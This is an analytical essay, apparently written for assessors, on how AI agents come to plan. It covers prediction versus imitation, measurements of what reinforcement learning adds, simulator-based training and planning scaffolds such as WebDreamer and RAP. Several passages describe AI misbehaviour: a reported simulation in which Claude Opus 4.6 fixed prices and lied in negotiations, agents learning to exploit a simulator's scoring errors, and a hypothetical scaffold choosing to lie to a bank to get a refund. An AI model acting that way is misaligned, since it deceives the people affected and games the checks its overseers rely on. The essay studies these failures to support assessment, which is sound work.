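The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that a model trained to predict human text isn't limited to the abilities of the people who wrote it. He supposes that the internet contains a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers and then the primes. The writer of the line "8,633, 89, 97" only had to multiply, but a model that has seen only 8,633 must find the factors to predict the rest. Factoring is much harder than multiplying, and no known method is practical for large enough primes.

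Ordinary text contains milder versions of the same problem. Scientists write down the results of an experiment after running it, while a predictor has to guess them from the description of the method. Predicting a spelling mistake takes knowledge of the writer, who makes it without effort. Someone asked for nonsense words can say "mongo" for no reason, but a predictor would have to know that person extremely well to give "mongo" a 20% chance in advance. Yudkowsky concludes that the training task is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if networks learned to do it by thinking like humans.

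The first half of this argument is sound if read narrowly. Training on prediction keeps favoring better predictions after a network reaches human level. But that doesn't guarantee the network will gain any particular ability, and Yudkowsky himself says that language models won't learn to factor large numbers this way. A network of limited size may find it easier to improve its predictions in other ways. Commenters on his post also noticed that its title makes a claim about what the trained networks are, but its examples all concern the training task, and evidence about the task doesn't establish how the networks think.

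In a footnote to *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes replies that Yudkowsky has in mind the human kind of prediction, in which a person expects something and then separately decides what to do about it, depending on what they want. That picture leads naturally to Yudkowsky's image of an actress behind the mask, who understands her character and has purposes of her own. In pretraining, the prediction is already the output, so there is no separate decision.

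The reply answers the actress example but not the prime-number example. A network could have no purposes of its own and still predict some things better than any person can. In normal use, this ability would be hard to notice. If the network gives "mongo" a 20% chance, software that samples from it will write "mongo" one time in five, and the result will look like an ordinary person talking nonsense. The ability becomes useful when someone applies the predictions to another purpose. A scaffold could describe ten experiments that nobody has run, have the network complete the results section for each, and pick the most promising. The system would then be planning with a world model that came entirely from prediction, and that model might be better than any writer's.

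### What the third category leaves open

An agent can belong to the third category, imitation, and also be either model-based or model-free in the decision-time sense. These categories can overlap because imitation is about where a behaviour came from, while the other two are about how the agent chooses.

Marks and colleagues give the example of a document that asks for 347 × 28 and begins a worked solution. A network can't have memorised every such sum, so it needs some procedure for multiplying to continue the solution reliably. Human text also contains people weighing up options, in project plans, chess commentary and letters about whether to move house. To continue such a text well when the options are new, a network may need to work out what each would lead to. It could do this in the text it writes or partly in its internal computation. Often it may not need to do this at all, because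 a typical-sounding decision is good enough.

Reward leaves the same question open, so origin and mechanism vary separately. A coding agent could have behaviours of all four kinds:

| | Recalls a response | Compares predicted outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Learned mainly from human text | Writes a summary after each change, because programmers usually do | Works through two unfamiliar database designs and picks the one it expects to fail less often |
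| Learned mainly from reward | Reruns the tests after every edit, because successful attempts did | Predicts which of three fixes will pass the tests before trying any |

The count in bits is relevant only to the rows. Even if pretraining supplied 99% of an agent's competence, the agent might still plan, because people plan and it learned from their writing.

The origin of an agent's competence matters for some questions about risk. Byrnes, for instance, worries less about imitators because he believes that niceness copied from people mostly lasts when circumstances change. But a model can also copy people's cheating. In a simulation described by Marks and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 had to run a business for maximum profit, and it fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. It may have been following a familiar script about ruthless traders or predicting that collusion would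 be profitable. A revaluation test that makes collusion unprofitable could help distinguish these explanations, provided the new terms don't match a familiar story about traders who respond to incentives.

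## Estimating how much reinforcement learning has added

An assessor can measure what outcome-based reinforcement learning has added to a model in at least four ways: its share of the training compute (the total amount of calculation), how far it moved the weights, by how many bits it raised the probability of success, and how many tasks the trained model solves that the base model fails to solve in many tries.

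These measures can give very different results for the same model. Suppose reinforcement learning takes up half of a model's training compute but changes its weights by only 0.1%. It raises the model's chance of proving a certain kind of theorem from one in a thousand per try to nearly 100%, a gain of about 10 bits in log-probability. Yet it makes almost no new theorems solvable, because the base model would have proved nearly all of them given 5,000 tries at each.

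### The growth of outcome-based training

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes o1, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, as among the first large-scale uses of reinforcement learning for reasoning. In 2025, DeepSeek-R1 became the first model with downloadable weights to match or surpass o1. DeepSeek also tried applying rewards directly to a base model, without supervised fine-tuning first. Outside researchers copied this approach, which lets them compare the same network before and after reward training. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) calls outcome-based training a standard part of developing a language model.

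Nobody can work out from that history, or from the finished model, what share of a particular commercial model's training compute went to reinforcement learning. An assessor needs the developer's figures for both stages of training, and should record the share as unknown without them.

### Equal compute, unequal change

Even if reinforcement learning's share of training compute were known, it could mislead readers about how much that training changed the model. In an interview with Liron, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, Steven Byrnes argues that equal amounts of compute can produce very unequal changes. Pretraining on 10,000 tokens of text gives 10,000 corrections, while outcome-based training gives a single result for an attempt of the same length.

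A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, and it carries that much only if the model succeeds half the time. For a success rate p, the average is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

If an attempt is scored only as a success or a failure, the score provides an average of 0.47 bits of information when the chance of success is 10%, and 0.011 bits when it is 0.1%. A developer can therefore use a great deal of compute on attempts from which the network learns almost nothing.

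Byrnes infers that reinforcement learning changes the weights much less than pretraining does. He hasn't measured this, and he points out that he doesn't work at a lab. Anyone with copies of the weights from before and after reinforcement learning could measure the change by subtracting one from the other.

The size of a change in the weights is a poor guide to how differently the model behaves, because a small change can have a large effect. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that recovered 73–90% of reasoning performance with rank-1 adapters. A rank-1 adapter changes a table of weights by adding a pattern built from one column and one row of numbers. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, it needs 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

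### Giving the base model many tries

The other two measures compare what the models can do. Researchers usually make this comparison with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a model has a 0.001 chance of producing a correct answer on each try, its chance of producing one at least once in 1,000 tries (pass@k with k = 1,000) is about 63%. Making such an answer nearly certain on the first try multiplies its probability by about 1,000, or about 10 bits. Byrnes gets the same figure, citing a paper that he reads as finding that a base model usually produces the trained model's answer within a thousand tries.

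Researchers estimate pass@k by generating n attempts, counting the correct ones, and calculating how often k of the n attempts, chosen at random, would include a correct one. If two of four attempts are correct, pass@2 is 5/6, because only one of the six pairs contains no correct attempt.

Pass@k can't prove that a base model is unable to solve a problem. A model that fails 1,000 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lucky guesses can also make a model appear able to solve a problem when it isn't. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest that researchers often use as a test, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses have a 63% chance of including the right answer to a given problem.

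To check whether the base model had guessed its correct answers, Yue and colleagues manually read its solutions to the hardest AIME problems it had answered correctly. They found at least one valid solution in five of the six clear cases. Guessing is less of a problem in programming tasks because a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

The base model's score on the first try is also hard to interpret. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on one such model, notes that base models often make formatting errors and that longer worked examples in the prompt generally raise their scores. Part of a model's gain from reward training may therefore come only from learning to present its answer in the required form.

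### Three studies that credit the base model

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after outcome-based training on mathematics, programming and problems with images, allowing up to 1,024 tries per problem. The trained models did better on the first try, but with enough tries the original models usually caught up and often overtook them. In one experiment, they trained a model with 7 billion weights on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on those problems and on 821 new ones.

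| Training steps | Practised problems, pass@1 | Practised problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The trained model became far more reliable, but it solved slightly fewer problems within 256 tries. Most of the gain after step 150 was specific to the problems it had practised. Its first-try score rose by 16 points on those and by 3 points on new ones.

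The pattern is similar for individual problems. On the 2024 AIME, a base model solved 23 problems, and the model trained from it solved 19 of those and no others. In a sample of programming tasks, a trained model solved 20, including one that its starting model had missed.

These results are good evidence that the training made few new problems solvable. The evidence that it made some problems unsolvable is weaker. On the easier benchmark MATH500, all six training algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared gave a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model. Yue and colleagues also claim that every line of reasoning the trained models use was already present in the base models, but this rests partly on an analysis of responses to only two problems.

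Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to get the same improvement without any training. Their method raises the base model's probability for each complete answer to the fourth power, so an answer that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. Because listing every possible answer is impossible, the software repeatedly rewrites an answer from a random point and keeps or rejects the new version, mainly by comparing the probabilities of the two versions.

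One method scores whole continuations by how probable the text is. It raised a 7-billion-weight mathematics model's score on MATH500 from 49.6% to 74.8%, compared with 78.5% after reward training. It thus recovered 87% of the gain from reward training, but generated nearly nine times as many tokens. Considering whole continuations looks a little like planning, but the method does not score them by what would happen if someone acted on the text.

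Some of Karan and Du's other comparisons are less informative. For one model, reward training barely improved the mathematics score and reduced the programming score from 21.3% to 13.4%, so outperforming that version is weak evidence about well-run reward training.

Venhoff and colleagues sorted the sentences that a trained model writes into 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step, such as checking a result or going back to try another approach. For each kind, they found a pattern of internal activity that makes the base model take such a step. They then let the base model write the answer. Wherever the two models disagreed about the next token, the trained model's internal activity determined which pattern to apply.

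For four models trained by reward, this combination recovered about 76% of the improvement on average and steered only about 5–12% of the tokens. When the researchers chose the patterns at random, recovery fell to 20–28%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that the base models already had most of the reasoning steps and that reward training mainly taught them when to use each one.

However, on the two harder sets of problems, recovery averages about 93% for the two smallest models but only about 52% for the two largest. In the larger models, reward training may have added more that this method couldn't reproduce.

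### Harder problems and longer tasks

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested Karan and Du's method on 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, which are harder than the MATH500 problems on which it had succeeded. The method gave no consistent improvement over always choosing the most probable next token. The long answers may have been part of the difficulty, since the method also made the model more likely to repeat itself or stop without a final answer.

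In one experiment, a base model wrote the answers, but its token was replaced with the one preferred by a version trained with reinforcement learning wherever the two models' first choices differed. Replacing these tokens, only 4% of the total, raised the first-try score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 18.4%, compared with 19.3% for the trained model. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model does, was enough to recover 35% of the gain.

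Each substituted token affects everything the base model writes after it, and the substitutions nearly doubled the length of the answers, so we can't conclude that rewards added only 4% of the trained model's skill. Knowing which token to change, and where, may be most of the skill. When Zhang and colleagues inserted words such as "Wait" by fixed rules, they didn't get the same benefit.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disagrees with Yue and colleagues, claiming that a curriculum, meaning practice in a planned order, can take a model beyond what its base model can do. This could work if practice on easier problems makes the early steps of a hard problem reliable, so that the model sometimes reaches the end and earns a reward.

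Long tasks make it harder to say what counts as a new ability. Suppose a task has 1,000 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A base model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes about once in 23,000 attempts, so it would probably fail even with 1,000 tries. If reinforcement learning raises this to 99.9%, the model finishes 37% of the time. The trained agent can now finish a task that was practically out of reach, although it has learned no new kind of step. Tests on short mathematics problems could therefore seriously underestimate what reinforcement learning adds to an agent that works for hours.

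### What the base model did only occasionally

Rewards can also change how an agent chooses without giving it any new reasoning steps. If a base model compares several options in one answer out of a hundred, and those comparisons lead to correct answers, rewards can make the comparisons routine, so that the agent plans at decision time much more often.

More written reasoning doesn't necessarily mean more planning, though. Yu and colleagues cut off a small model's reasoning at different points, before and after outcome-based training on 40 kinds of puzzle, and measured how much its probability of giving the same final answer changed. Accuracy generally rose, but on 19 of the 40 the answer depended less on the written reasoning after training. Where it depended very little, a model trained to answer immediately did about as well or better. In those cases, training seems to have improved the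 model's ability to answer directly, which is closer to recall than to planning.

Dependence on reasoning rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy had improved by more than 50 points, so an assessor can't treat a higher score as evidence of more planning, even if the model writes out a plan before answering.

### When a model inherits the results of another's rewards

A model can benefit from reinforcement learning without receiving any rewards itself. In distillation, developers train a model to imitate the answers of a stronger one. If the stronger model learned to reason by trial and error, using rewards, the weaker model may copy some of what it learned.

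Yue and colleagues found that a distilled model solved more problems than its base model at every number of tries they tested. Venhoff and colleagues' method recovered only 11% of the improvement in distilled models. This suggests that these models had learned or substantially changed some of their reasoning steps, but the method may instead work less well on them.

The label "base model" doesn't show where a model's reasoning came from either. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* describes a base model whose training included a reasoning stage. If a developer fills such a stage with text from reward-trained models, comparing the base model with a later version trained by reinforcement learning will underestimate how much reinforcement learning has contributed.

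### From small experiments to frontier models

Most of these studies used models with between 0.5 and 32 billion weights, and the models usually answered in a single response, without tools. Byrnes uses such results in his estimate of 10 bits but isn't sure how far to trust papers from outside the labs, because outside researchers may not know the best methods. The experiments show that making existing abilities more reliable can greatly improve first-try success, but not how much of a frontier agent's improvement from reinforcement learning comes from this.

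Yue and colleagues give a reason to expect their result to hold more widely. Programs that learned Go from scratch could discover new strategies, but a language model has far more possible actions at each step. Attempts that differ greatly from what it learned in pretraining are mostly nonsense and get no reward, so training tends to keep the model close to what it already does.

But they leave open whether much more training would eventually take a model beyond what its base model can do. They also suggest that repeated interaction with an environment could supply new experience, which a frontier coding agent gets when it runs programs and reads the errors. Their finding is a reasonable starting assumption for a model that answers short questions, but assessing an agent trained on long tasks with tools requires evidence about that agent.

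### Records to request from the developer

| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Compute used in each training stage, with generating attempts and updating weights listed separately | The share spent on rewards, and how much of it went into changing the network |
| Copies of the weights from before and after reward training | The size and location of the change |
| Attempts by both copies on the same tasks, with prompts and scoring rules | The gain in bits, and the tasks that only the trained copy solves |
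| The tasks used for reward training, their automatic checks, and success rates over time | Which behaviour the rewards strengthened, and whether the test tasks resemble practised ones |
| The sources of all training text, including text written by other models | Whether the model inherited abilities that another model learned from rewards |

If the developer will provide only one of these, the assessor should ask for both copies of the weights, or permission to run them, so that the assessor can repeat the other comparisons independently. If a task takes hours, a thousand attempts may cost too much. The assessor can instead save the trained agent's progress at several points in a successful attempt and have the earlier copy continue from each one. If the earlier copy finishes from most of these points but rarely from the beginning, it is probably unreliable over long stretches. If it keeps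 failing at the same step, that step is the best place to look for something the trained agent learned from rewards.

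## Checking whether the agent was trained in a simulated environment

An agent that learns to book travel or run a server needs an environment to practise in. Real websites and servers are slow, costly and hard to reset after a mistake, so some developers have a language model generate the environment's responses instead. The agent then learns partly from simulated events, so its training counts as model-based under the training definition. The simulator's predictions about the results of actions affect what the agent learns to do.

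### From Dyna to a language model that plays the environment

The method goes back to Dyna, the program in the earlier lever example. Richard Sutton described it in papers from 1990 and 1991. A Dyna agent learns from each real step and records the result in a world model. Between real steps, it picks situations and actions it has met before and learns from the results the model predicts. If it simulates 20 steps for every real one, 1,000 real steps give it 21,000 updates.

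A language model can take the place of Dyna's world model wherever the environment communicates in text. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, call their version DreamGym. A practice attempt at buying a product goes like this:

1. The agent reads the task and a description of the shop's page, and writes an action, such as a search.
2. A second language model, the simulator, receives the action, the task, the history of the attempt and a few similar steps from stored records.
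3. The simulator reasons in writing about what the action would cause and then writes the next page. An invalid action leads to a failure page.
4. The agent acts on the new page, and the two models alternate until the attempt ends.
5. The simulator judges whether the agent completed the task, and gives a reward of 1 if it did and 0 otherwise.
6. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm strengthens the actions that led to success.

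Chen and colleagues trained the simulator on records of agents using the original environments, to which another language model had added explanations of why each action led to its result. The simulator describes a page as a list of its items, without the underlying code. Chen and colleagues argue that practice doesn't have to be perfectly realistic, as long as it is varied, informative and right about cause and effect.

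The simulator affects which tasks the agent practises as well as what happens during them. It generates new tasks by varying those that the agent sometimes solves and sometimes fails, which it identifies by the variance of the rewards. Over eight attempts, the variance is 0.25 with four successes, 0.11 with one, and 0 with none or eight.

### How closely the simulator follows the agent

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang et al., 2026), a survey of text-based world models, classifies training in simulated environments by how tightly it couples the simulator to the agent.

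| The simulator's part | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| It writes whole attempts once, and the agent imitates them | Simia-SFT, WebSynthesis | The agent learns only from situations in the stored attempts |
| It responds to every action while the agent trains | DreamGym, Simia-RL | The agent can wander into situations that the simulator gets wrong |
| It trains along with the agent | DynaWeb, WebEvolver | Training can become unstable, and there is little evidence outside web tasks |

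Both Simia methods come from *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025), by Li, Inan and colleagues. Their simulator works from the history so far, the agent's tool specifications, the response format and an example attempt, without access to the real environment. Simia-SFT expands a small set of example attempts into more than 90,000 artificial steps for the agent to imitate, while Simia-RL has the same language model respond to the agent and calculate its reward.

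In each round, WebEvolver fine-tunes the agent and the simulator on successful attempts, then uses the updated simulator to generate new web pages for the next round. DynaWeb updates both in a single loop and mixes a small share of real expert attempts into the simulated ones. Some real data seems necessary, because a simulator retrained only on its own output has nothing to correct its errors.

### Comparisons with the real environment

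The "real" environment in these studies is usually a benchmark program. WebShop is a mock online shop, ALFWorld is a text game about household tasks, and WebArena is a set of working replicas of websites. An agent that does well in them has still not used the live web.

Chen and colleagues trained three small language models with two reinforcement learning algorithms each. Averaged over the six combinations, their success rates were:

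| Training | Agent's real steps | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real environment | 80,000 | 64.2% | 69.5% | 6.4% |
| Simulator only | 0 | 62.5% | 63.9% | 11.8% |
| Simulator, then real environment | 5,000 | 70.2% | 70.9% | 12.2% |

Simulated practice nearly matched real practice on WebShop and fell 5.6 points short on ALFWorld. Adding a little real practice gave the best average on every benchmark. Simulated practice beat real practice on WebArena, but this is weak evidence that the simulator is accurate, because WebArena's sites can't be reset reliably and real training there hardly works. The article's text gives success on WebArena as above 30%, but its results range from 9.1% to 14.5%. The zero in the table excludes the recorded real steps used to train the simulator.

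*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* reports that Simia-RL did better than reinforcement learning in the real environment on OfficeBench, a set of office tasks. The survey suggests this is because simulated responses are more consistent and so easier to learn from. That guess is plausible, but the comparison doesn't test it.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, checked the simulators directly. They fine-tuned language models with 7 and 8 billion weights on tens of thousands of attempts, mostly by GPT-4o. The smaller model predicted the next observation word for word 99.9% of the time on ALFWorld and 79% of the time on WebShop. If every error ruined an attempt, about 90% of ten-step attempts on WebShop would fail for that reason.

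Many of the simulator's errors are harmless. The researchers let seven agents act in the simulator and then replayed the same actions in the real environment. The replayed attempts succeeded 96% as often as the agents' ordinary attempts on ALFWorld and 67% as often on WebShop. Supplying real search results at the start raised GPT-4o's ratio on WebShop from 56% to nearly 100%, which suggests that the simulator's invented search results caused most of the shortfall.

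High word-for-word accuracy can also mislead, because a predicted shop page may match the real one almost perfectly but omit the product the agent needs.

*From Word to World* also compared small models trained to imitate either 1,000 successful simulated attempts or 1,000 successful real ones. The two did equally well in a text game about science experiments, and about equally well on WebShop. This is good evidence that simulated examples can replace real ones for imitation, but an agent that imitates stored examples cannot search for the simulator's weak points.

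### Model-based training and the agent it produces

The simulator makes this training model-based, but the finished agent normally runs without it unless a developer attaches it as part of a scaffold. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) describes the usual practice of training a policy in simulation and deploying it unchanged in the real environment.

None of DreamGym's six steps requires the agent to predict anything. The agent could learn to buy products by a fixed routine of searching, opening the first match, checking the size and paying, or it could learn to predict where each link leads before choosing one.

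An assessor should therefore record two findings, for example "trained on simulated experience" and "no evidence yet on whether it compares outcomes before acting".

### Learning the simulator's mistakes

Reinforcement learning favours actions the simulator scores highly, including those it overrates. Suppose an agent makes eight proposals that are all worthless, and the simulator's scores contain normally distributed random errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring proposal will score about 1.4 on average. Training makes proposals like it more common. If the simulator consistently overrates that kind of proposal, the agent will make more and more of them, even if it doesn't recognise the error or intend to exploit it.

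Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*. Their agent proposes changes to how a small language model is trained, such as a different optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights). Testing a proposal requires training the small model from scratch, which can take 45 hours of processor time. A frozen copy of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol instead predicts how much each proposal would help, using the results of 100 real experiments as a guide.

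When those 100 results stayed fixed, the simulator's accuracy at picking the better of two proposals fell from 72% early in training to 37% by step 128, below the 50% expected from guessing. In one case, the simulator predicted gains of between 0.7 and 1.25 for an optimizer change whose real score was −1.46. The agent went from including that change in 30% of its proposals for that type of model to including it in 79%.

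Lin and colleagues reduced the problem by stopping periodically to run the proposals that the simulator rated highest and adding the real results to its records. The share of proposals with the bad optimizer change then fell to 8%, and the simulator still picked the better of two proposals at least 61% of the time. When they ran randomly chosen proposals from the agent instead of the highest-rated ones, the final agent's average gain was 36% smaller.

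The simulator was still useful for training despite being exploited. In real experiments on new tasks, the agent with the corrected simulator improved models by an average of 0.017 bits per byte, a measure of how well they predict text. GPT-6 Sol's own proposals improved them by 0.007. An agent whose simulator received 100 extra random results before training, but no corrections during it, achieved 0.015. Lin and colleagues estimated that training an agent by reinforcement learning on real experiments alone would take 25,600 runs and over $16 million. They never did this, so they could compare real and simulated training only on cost, not on how well the resulting agents performed.

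Mistakes also build up within a long attempt. Deshpande (2026), in *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models*, checked simulated states automatically and found that 96.8% passed in the first five steps and 91.7% after step 25, compared with 96.1% and 89.4% for a more conventional language model. The better simulator also tended to repeat tool errors once one had occurred. An agent that practised in it might learn to give up after the first error, though this is an inference from the simulator's fault, and Deshpande did not observe it in an agent.

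### Consequences that the simulator leaves out

A simulator can also leave out the consequences of an action. Suppose an agent has to free disk space and deletes a folder of backups. In a real company, somebody might discover the loss weeks later. The simulator may write "folder deleted, 40 GB free", mark the task complete and end the attempt. The reward then makes the agent more likely to delete backups again. A real test server could have the same gap if the check measures only disk space, but any later step that needs the deleted files will fail. In a simulation, that step fails only if the simulator keeps track of the loss.

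There is some evidence that simulators are too easy for agents. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* cites an experiment in which researchers replaced a simulated user, played by GPT-4o, with a model trained on 384,000 real conversations. The agents' success dropped sharply, because GPT-4o had been too cooperative, which hid their weaknesses. The experiment tested agents but didn't train them, so it doesn't show that training with easy users makes an agent careless with difficult ones, though it does give a reason to check for that effect.

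Developers can also use their control over the simulator to add consequences. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a single language model that simulates seven kinds of environment, including terminals, websites and Android phones. Its developers report that agents that practised with deliberately added difficulties outperformed agents trained only in real environments. The same approach could expose an agent to the loss of a company's backups without destroying any real ones. Whether the agent learns the right lesson would depend on how the simulator portrays the loss and how the loss affects the reward.

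### When one network both predicts and acts

DreamGym uses separate networks for the agent and the simulator, so training the simulator to predict doesn't teach the agent to predict. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) trains one network to do both jobs. The network first acts in the environment, then practises predicting what followed each action. It receives a reward when its prediction is close enough in meaning to the real result. A second stage of training rewards it for completing tasks.

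| Training | ALFWorld | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 13.0% | 31.9% |
| Prediction only | 32.6% | 38.8% |
| Task rewards only | 81.0% | 38.0% |
| Prediction, then task rewards | 87.9% | 43.7% |

Unlike Dyna, the method trains the agent on the environment's actual responses and never on the agent's own predictions. However, τ²-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks, uses a language model to play the customer. The extra stage added 6.9 points on ALFWorld and 5.7 on τ²-Bench compared with training on task rewards alone.

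Training the network only on prediction more than doubled its success on ALFWorld, although no reward depended on completing a task. What it learned about consequences evidently helped it act. It may now compare predicted outcomes, or, more simply, it may have learned facts such as that a closed drawer must be opened first, which would reduce mistakes without any looking ahead. The scores are consistent with both explanations.

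Other developers train agents to compare possible futures. *Dyna-Mind* teaches agents to simulate alternative futures in their written reasoning before they act, so despite its name, it aims at planning at decision time rather than background planning. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* reports that its agents succeeded more often when their simulations were more accurate. We would expect this correlation if the agents rely on their predictions, but a generally more capable agent would also be better at both simulating and acting.

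The worry about planners applies only if the agent uses its predictions to choose actions. A network trained to predict outcomes may start using its predictions this way, but of these two methods, only *Dyna-Mind* explicitly trains the agent to do so.

### Finding out what happened in training

An agent's behaviour rarely reveals whether it practised in a simulator, so the assessor has to ask the developer what produced the environment's responses during training. "A synthetic environment" is too vague an answer because it could mean either of two kinds. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes environments that run on explicit rules, such as program code, from those in which a neural network generates the responses. Even if a language model wrote the code for the first kind, the assessor can read it and run it again with the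 same result. The second kind can respond differently each time, and its mistakes are harder to find.

If a neural network generated the responses, the assessor should find out whether it also scored the agent's attempts, whether it shared weights with the agent, and how often the developer checked it against real results. The most useful records are attempts from early and late in training that the simulator marked as successful. The assessor can replay their actions in the real environment, or in a disposable copy if they could do damage. If 90% of the early successes also succeed on replay but only 50% of the late ones do, the agent has probably learned to exploit the simulator's mistakes or has moved into situations that the simulator predicts poorly. Reading the attempts that failed on replay should show which of these happened, and which of the agent's habits to test before anyone relies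 on it.

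## Checking whether the surrounding software plans

An agent that practised in a simulator usually works without it afterwards, but the scaffold can supply a new one by having a language model predict the effect of each possible action before the agent acts. This kind of planning is the easiest to detect because an assessor can read the program code that carries it out.

A scaffold doesn't have to plan. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a harness that loops through reasoning, acting and observing. Such a loop can run for hours without comparing two possible futures.

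### One decision, step by step

WebDreamer, a scaffold for browsing websites, does compare them. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, describe a loop with five steps:

1. A language model proposes several actions and drops the irrelevant ones.
2. For each remaining action, a language model predicts how the page would change.
3. A language model judges whether the predicted result completes the task (1), is on track (0.5) or is wrong (0), and the scaffold averages several such judgements.
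4. The scaffold executes the action with the highest average.
5. The agent observes the real page, and the loop starts again.

Simulating first makes sense on the web because the agent can't take back many actions, such as submitting an order.

Suppose a customer asks an agent of this kind to get her money back for a broken kettle.

| Proposed action | Predicted outcome | Four judgements | Average |
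|---|---|---|---|
| Open the shop's returns form | The form asks for an order number, and a refund follows in two weeks | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Start a chat with the shop | After a wait, the shop offers a replacement | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Tell the bank that the payment was fraudulent | The bank returns the money at once | 1, 1, 0.5, 1 | 0.875 |

The agent lies to the bank even if lying to a bank never earned a reward in training. If the developer adds a line to the scoring prompt saying that any false statement makes a result wrong, the lie scores 0 and the agent opens the returns form instead. The language model's weights are the same in both cases.

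The scaffold can choose only among the actions that the model proposes, but a rare action is more likely to appear when the model generates more proposals. Search can therefore make a rare tendency common without any training. Suppose the model proposes the lie 2% of the time. An agent that acts on its first proposal then lies in 2% of such cases. If the scaffold instead collects 20 independent proposals and always scores the lie highest, the agent lies in 33% of cases, because the lie appears at least once in that share of them.

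### Looking several steps ahead

Looking further ahead quickly produces too many futures to examine. With five options at each step, there are 15,625 six-step plans. Monte Carlo tree search, a method from game-playing programs, spends its effort on the more promising ones. Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, used it in a scaffold called RAP, in which one language model both proposes actions and predicts their results. In the tree, each node is a situation and each branch is an action. RAP repeats four phases:

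- **Selection.** Starting from the present situation, it follows branches to the edge of the tree. At each fork it takes the action with the highest value of Q + w√(ln N / n), where Q is the estimated future reward, N counts the visits to the situation, n counts the visits to the result of that action, and w sets how much to favour neglected actions.
- **Expansion.** The model proposes new actions from there and predicts the result of each.
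- **Simulation.** RAP plays one of these futures through to an end, choosing the action with the best immediate reward at each step.
- **Back-propagation.** It uses the rewards along the path to update Q for every action on it.

Suppose the search has visited a situation ten times, taking one action eight times and another twice, with Q values of 0.6 and 0.5 respectively. With w = 1, the totals are 1.14 and 1.57, so the search takes the less-tried action next. After a fixed number of rounds, RAP typically outputs the path that earned the highest reward.

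The classification depends on what the search predicts. In Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks, RAP predicts where the blocks will be after a move. In mathematics, its "actions" are sub-questions and its "situations" are the quantities worked out so far. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the environment in work of this kind is the growing text. A scaffold that searches over lines of a proof therefore meets the search definition but not the decision-time definition, as in the earlier factoring example.

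### How errors add up

If each predicted step is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all ten steps of a plan are right about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Comparing three such plans takes thirty predictions, and all thirty are right about 21% of the time. To predict all ten steps of one plan correctly 90% of the time, the model would need about 99% accuracy per step.

This calculation is partly too pessimistic, because many errors don't change which action looks best, and an agent that observes the real result after each action can discard its old predictions and plan again. But errors aren't independent, since a wrong prediction makes the next one more likely to be wrong.

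Gu and colleagues found that WebDreamer's advantage shrank when it looked two or three steps ahead instead of one. The model tended to propose useful-looking clicks on items that weren't on the predicted page, so every simulated future began to look promising. A scaffold may therefore choose the next click well but predict almost nothing about what will happen in a month. Anyone arguing that an agent will carry out a long scheme needs evidence that it predicts well over that length of time.

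### Where the objective sits

In the kettle example, the objective is partly in the customer's request and partly in the scoring prompt. Other scaffolds put it elsewhere, and some places are easier to inspect than others.

| Place | Example | How to inspect it |
|---|---|---|
| User's instruction | "Get my money back" | Read it |
| Scoring prompt | WebDreamer's question about progress | Read it, and test it on invented outcomes |
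| Program code | RAP's count of how many of the puzzle's goal conditions hold | Read it |
| A network trained to score | A model that rates each step of a proof | Test it on many cases, because its weights contain no readable statement of the goal |
| The model's own probabilities | RAP's bonus for moves that the model considers likely | Remove the bonus and compare the choices |

When RAP solves Blocksworld, its code combines the number of goal conditions met with the probability the language model assigns to the action. It therefore searches partly for a solved puzzle and partly for what a typical solver would do next, so its objective still includes some imitation. Other systems use a weighted sum of three or more scores, and what those agents are searching for can't be stated in a single sentence.

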